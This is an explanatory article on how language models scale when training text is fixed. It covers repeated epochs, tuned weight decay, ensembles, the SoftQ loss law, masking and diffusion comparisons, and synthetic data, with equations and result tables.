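A record of loss by date doesn't show whether the models were data-limited or parameter-limited. In the example of training smaller networks so that they take less compute to run, networks of 70, 35 and 17.5 billion parameters reach the same loss with 1.4, 3.6 and 29 trillion tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter network, 1 percent more tokens would help about as much as 1 percent more parameters, but the extra tokens would help the smallest network much less.

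Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would show whether the models improved faster than their training computation grew, but it would not separate the effects of N and D, since computation fixes only their product. Separating them would require N and D for each model, and also a sweep that held data and methods constant, because OpenAI changed these along the way.

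The mix of training text also affects this loss. The test set consists of code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code and less of everything else, with N and D unchanged. The curves also cover only pretraining. In December 2026 Kaplan, the lead researcher of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Because the curves leave out that computation, they cannot show how much of a developer's total budget went into either tokens or parameters.

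## Language models with a fixed amount of text: how far parameters can replace data

Compute-optimal formulas assume that a developer can always find more text, which is already false for many languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives 100 million tokens as a realistic amount of filtered web text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, about 14,000 times less than the amount used to train Chinchilla. English text may also run short. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

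When the number of unique tokens, n, is fixed but computation is not, a developer can train a larger network, pass over the text more times, or train several networks. The question is how much additional text these methods can replace.

### Repeated passes over the same text

In 2023 most developers trained language models on each token only once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 networks, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs, and found that repeating text a few times worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. A network with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

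To describe this, they replaced the tokens processed in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number. For E epochs it is about

$$D_{\text{eff}} = n\left[1+15\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/15}\right)\right]$$

Four passes over the text count as 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes count as 10.5 times as much. Further passes never raise this above 16 times. The same kind of discount applies to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number.

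In this formula, extra passes and parameters never raise the loss, but in the experiments they eventually did. With 100 million tokens, the loss was lowest at roughly 20 to 60 times the parameters and epochs of a compute-optimal single pass, and it rose beyond that. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable regularization to prevent the rise.

Larger networks also lose more from repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained 175 networks with 23 to 361 million parameters, and compared each one that repeated its text with one of the same size that processed equally many fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was close to

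$$0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(E-1)\,N}{n}$$

For four passes over a billion tokens, this gives 0.0015 for a network with 30 million parameters and 0.018 for one with 300 million. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. With 500 million tokens, their fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more computation than that makes the network worse within the range they tested. Repeating each portion of the text before moving on to the next, instead of spreading the repeats across training, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

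Researchers disagree about whether a network trained with limited computation should be smaller or larger when text is also scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended a smaller network and more epochs than Chinchilla's formula gives. Chai and Xiong found that the best network is slightly larger than with unlimited text, because networks learn less from repeated tokens than from fresh ones. Stern and colleagues found a larger increase. On a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, their best networks had about 180 million parameters when text was plentiful and 561 to 708 million when only 100 million tokens were available.

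### Stronger weight decay

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so the size at which more computation starts to do harm may depend on that recipe. Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. They first kept the weight decay at the usual value of 0.1 and tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs for each network size. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75 nats per token.

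Then they tuned the weight decay as well, separately for each size. The best value rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for 600 million and 1.4 billion, about 30 times the usual setting, while the best number of epochs fell from 16 to 8. With these settings, the loss fell at every step up in size and followed

$$\text{loss} = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the curve is already within 0.04 of its limit. That network has seven parameters for every token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. By the rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, it would have needed about 29 billion tokens to avoid overfitting.

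The tuning had to be redone at each size. When Kim and colleagues used the best weight decay for 150 million parameters on the larger networks, the loss no longer fell steadily with N. Similarly, the best ridge penalty removes the peak in linear regression's error, but a poor one does not. The largest network had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter network had 24, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could have contributed to the largest network's poor result under the standard settings.

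### Several networks instead of a larger one

In this fit, a single network's loss cannot fall below 3.43, even with unlimited parameters. Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles, training several networks of the same size from different starting weights, with the text in a different order for each, and averaging their outputs. Three networks with 300 million parameters each were enough. As the number of networks K grew, the ensemble's loss approached a limit of 3.34, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/K.

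The best settings for a single network differed from the best settings for a network in an ensemble. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay raised the loss of a single 300-million-parameter network from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the ensemble's limiting loss to 3.27. Overfitted networks make more errors, but Kim and colleagues suggest that they also learn different things from the same text, so averaging them reduces the loss more. Network size still affected the loss, since ensembles of 150-million-parameter networks never reached 3.43. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large networks gave a loss of 3.17.

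Training the networks independently appears essential. In an early test, Kim and colleagues trained ten networks jointly, as if they were one, and the result beat a single network by only 0.02. The benefit of adding parameters therefore depends heavily on how the developer trains them.

The finished network also did not need the extra parameters. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight networks, 2.4 billion parameters in all, then trained a new 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of the real and generated text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best network of that size trained on the real text alone. So the loss of 3.57 was not the approximation error of a 300-million-parameter network, which can represent a much better solution than ordinary training found.

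### How computation becomes "5.17 times less data"

To convert these gains into equivalent amounts of text, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the standard recipe's best loss at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 million tokens, then used it to estimate how much text that recipe would need to match each improved one. The curve has an exponent of about 0.235 and a floor of about 1.9. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe's loss is 1.85 above the floor and the best extrapolated ensemble's is 1.27 above it. Matching the ensemble would therefore take the standard recipe (1.85/1.27)^(1/0.235) ≈ 5 times as much text, close to the 5.17 times they report.

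| Recipe, trained on 200 million tokens | Text the standard recipe would need | Ratio | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 418 million | 2.09 | measured |
| One network, unlimited parameters | 458 million | 2.29 | extrapolated |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | 750 million | 3.75 | measured |
| Unlimited networks of unlimited size | 1,034 million | 5.17 | extrapolated |

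All of these text amounts lie within the range that Kim and colleagues measured, so only the number and size of the networks are extrapolated. The 5.17 is a fitted limit that rests on another fitted limit, and they advise treating such limits as rough estimates. The 3.75 is more reliable, but it took 7 billion parameters, or 35 for each token. The ratios also depend on a weakly regularized baseline, and more than half of the measured gain in data disappears when the comparison is with the best regularized single network.

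### Scarce text costs large networks more

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens, tuning the number of epochs, the weight decay and the learning rate for each of the 20 combinations. The table compares the results for 100 and 400 million tokens. The losses for 400 million tokens were calculated from the paper's predictions and prediction errors, and the differences were calculated from unrounded losses.

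| Parameters | Loss, 100 million tokens | Loss, 400 million tokens | Measured difference | Difference in the additive fit | Difference in the SoftQ fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 3.62 | 3.34 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 140 million | 3.47 | 3.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 257 million | 3.42 | 3.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 664 million | 3.37 | 2.95 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.34 | 2.90 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

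Quadrupling the text lowers the loss by 0.27 for the smallest network and 0.44 for the largest. An additive law cannot produce this difference with any constants or exponents, because it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every network size. Videau and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between text and network size in their grids.

### The SoftQ law

The law that Xu and colleagues propose instead builds on *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which suggested that a network learns discrete skills, called quanta, in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed to predict text with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). After a network has learned the first m skills, the remaining ones have a combined frequency proportional to m^(−α), so the loss above the floor is also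 proportional to m^(−α).

As in the feature-count models, N and n each limit m. If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the number of skills a network can store is proportional to N. The number of skills with enough examples in the text is proportional to n^(1/(1+α)), the same power of n as in Sous and Winer's model of rare features. Extra passes over the text add no new examples of rare skills.

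Michaud combined the two limits into one formula, the quanta law, in a 2026 essay, and William Merrill and colleagues derived the same exponents at about the same time. Xu and colleagues added one more constant, ρ, to get SoftQ, short for "soft quanta":

$$\text{loss} = \text{floor}+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}}+\frac{B}{n^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

- **A/N^ρ** represents the limit on storage, and shrinks as the network grows.
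- **B/n^(ρ/(1+α))** represents the limit on examples, and shrinks as the text grows.
- **α** sets how quickly skills become rarer, and with it how fast the loss falls.
- **ρ** sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other. When ρ is large, the tighter limit alone determines the loss. When it is small, both matter over a wide range of sizes. With ρ = 1, SoftQ is the quanta law.

The loss approaches its floor as N^(−α) when text is unlimited, and always more slowly, as n^(−α/(1+α)), when parameters are unlimited. The feature-count models with noisy outputs have the same two exponents. SoftQ has the same form as the formula of Videau and colleagues, but it ties the three exponents together, so it has one fewer constant.

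Xu and colleagues compared four laws on all 20 combinations, on the five 400-million-token results after fitting the laws only to the smaller amounts of text, and on Kim and colleagues' separate grid. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the loss.

| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicting the 400-million-token results | Grid of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Chinchilla) | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
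| Effective data (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

An error of 0.008 is about as large as the random variation between runs that Kim and colleagues measured for a 300-million-parameter network, so a better formula could reduce it only slightly. However, the prediction test is fairly easy, because it extends the text only from 300 to 400 million tokens.

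### What more parameters are worth in text

With N and n in billions, the fit of Xu and colleagues is

$$\text{loss} = 0.306+\left(\frac{39.3}{N^{0.796}}+\frac{92.4}{n^{0.697}}\right)^{0.179}$$

For an infinitely large network the parameter term vanishes, leaving

$$\text{loss} = 0.306+2.249\,n^{-0.125}$$

At 100 million tokens, the network with 1.4 billion parameters had an average loss of 3.347 over five runs. Infinitely many parameters would lower the loss by about 0.04, to a limit of about 3.305. Doubling the text would lower that limit by about 0.25, to about 3.06. According to the full formula, increasing the text by 10 percent, to 110 million tokens, would lower the 1.4-billion-parameter network's loss as much as making the network infinitely large.

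Going from 664 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the measured loss by 0.03 at 100 million tokens and by 0.05 at 400 million. Quadrupling the text lowered the largest network's loss by 0.44, or about 0.22 per doubling.

For smaller networks the result can be the opposite. The 1 percent comparison from the opening section gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Saved by 1% more text | Saved by 1% more parameters |
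|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 100 million | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |
| 72 million | 400 million | 0.0013 | 0.0028 |
| 1.4 billion | 100 million | 0.0036 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4 billion | 400 million | 0.0028 | 0.0005 |

The two savings are equal at about 54 million parameters for 100 million tokens and 181 million parameters for 400 million tokens. A network with more than roughly half a parameter per token is therefore data-limited in this fit. The compute-optimal sweeps balance the two at about 20 tokens per parameter, but there each extra token also requires more computation. Here computation is not limited, so adding parameters remains worthwhile at much higher ratios of parameters to tokens.

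The constants in SoftQ are less certain than the fit suggests. When Xu and colleagues fitted it to the grid of Kim and colleagues, α was 0.59 instead of 0.14, and the floor was 2.44 instead of 0.31. Within the measured range, the two sets of constants predict similar gains from more text. For an infinitely large network, going from 200 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.24 with one set and 0.23 with the other. But at 100 billion tokens, the set with the higher floor predicts a loss of 2.54, while the other predicts 1.57. The form of the law has held up on two grids, but neither set of constants is fit for extrapolation.

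### Masked inputs and diffusion models

A diffusion language model does not write from left to right. It learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, and generates text by starting from masks and replacing them. In 2025 two groups reported that such models do better than ordinary ones when text is limited. Both used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which is far too low for ordinary networks in this setting. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens and then raised the weight decay:

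| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

The advantage of diffusion models disappears once both kinds of model are trained with strong weight decay. The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the table does not show that diffusion models are worse.

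The last row shows the effect of using this masking with ordinary networks. Xu and colleagues trained them on each passage twice, once intact and once with some of the input tokens masked. They argue that a large network can fit a small training set by memorizing details that identify each passage, and that masking sometimes hides those details. They proved this for a simple linear model, in which the benefit grows with the size of the network. In the experiments, the gain grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at the two largest sizes, nearly as much as the 0.04 that infinitely many parameters would add. Masking helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much at 100 million.

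### A contest on 100 million tokens

*NanoGPT Slowrun* is a public benchmark with the same constraints. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard baseline trained on a billion tokens. The ensemble used ten times less text than the baseline and had 180 parameters per training token. This factor of ten is larger than the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured, but it again depends on how well the developers tuned the baseline, and entrants have improved the training recipe in many ways besides adding parameters.

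### Generated text in place of real text

Extra computation can also go into producing more text. In 2026 Kim and other researchers had a model rephrase whole documents, and the loss on real web text fell as they generated more versions. But the data may then no longer be fixed, because a model trained on other sources can add knowledge that the original documents lack. In 2025 Kim and colleagues avoided this by generating text with an ensemble trained only on the same 200 million tokens. Mixing in the real text was essential in that study. A 300-million-parameter network trained only on text from another network of the same size had a loss of 4.07, against 3.71 for the network that generated the text. Training on equal parts of real and generated text gave a loss of 3.44.

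Stern and colleagues trained networks first on artificial data containing no natural language (nested brackets, simulated grids of changing cells, or lists of declared names and values) and then on real text. This method, called pre-pretraining, is meant to teach the network general skills such as tracking nested structure. With 100 million real tokens and a fixed computation budget, spending 1, 5 or 10 percent of the budget on artificial data always led to a higher loss on real text than spending all of it on more passes over the real text.

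Training on artificial data in addition to the full budget for real text helped a 336-million-parameter network at 50 and 100 million real tokens. With well-chosen starting weights, the benefit had vanished by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also found that networks began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as training on real text started.

### The scale of these tests

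Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens for training from scratch, and Xu and colleagues at most 400 million. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion. A network with seven parameters for each of those tokens would have about 109 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs would take some 2,000 times as much computation as training Llama did. Developers with trillions of tokens therefore still have far too little computation to use such a recipe.

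Kim and colleagues' data curves have similar exponents for all three recipes, so the saving in text would be about the same at any scale. But they measured only an eightfold range of text, and the two SoftQ fits show how far such curves can diverge outside the range they were fitted to.

In an experiment closer to how developers might use these methods, the researchers took an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model and continued training eight copies of it on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on all 73 billion available tokens scored 39.2 percent. The comparison favors the ensemble because its members also trained with smaller batches, which alone had raised a single copy's score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Strong weight decay did not help in this setting.
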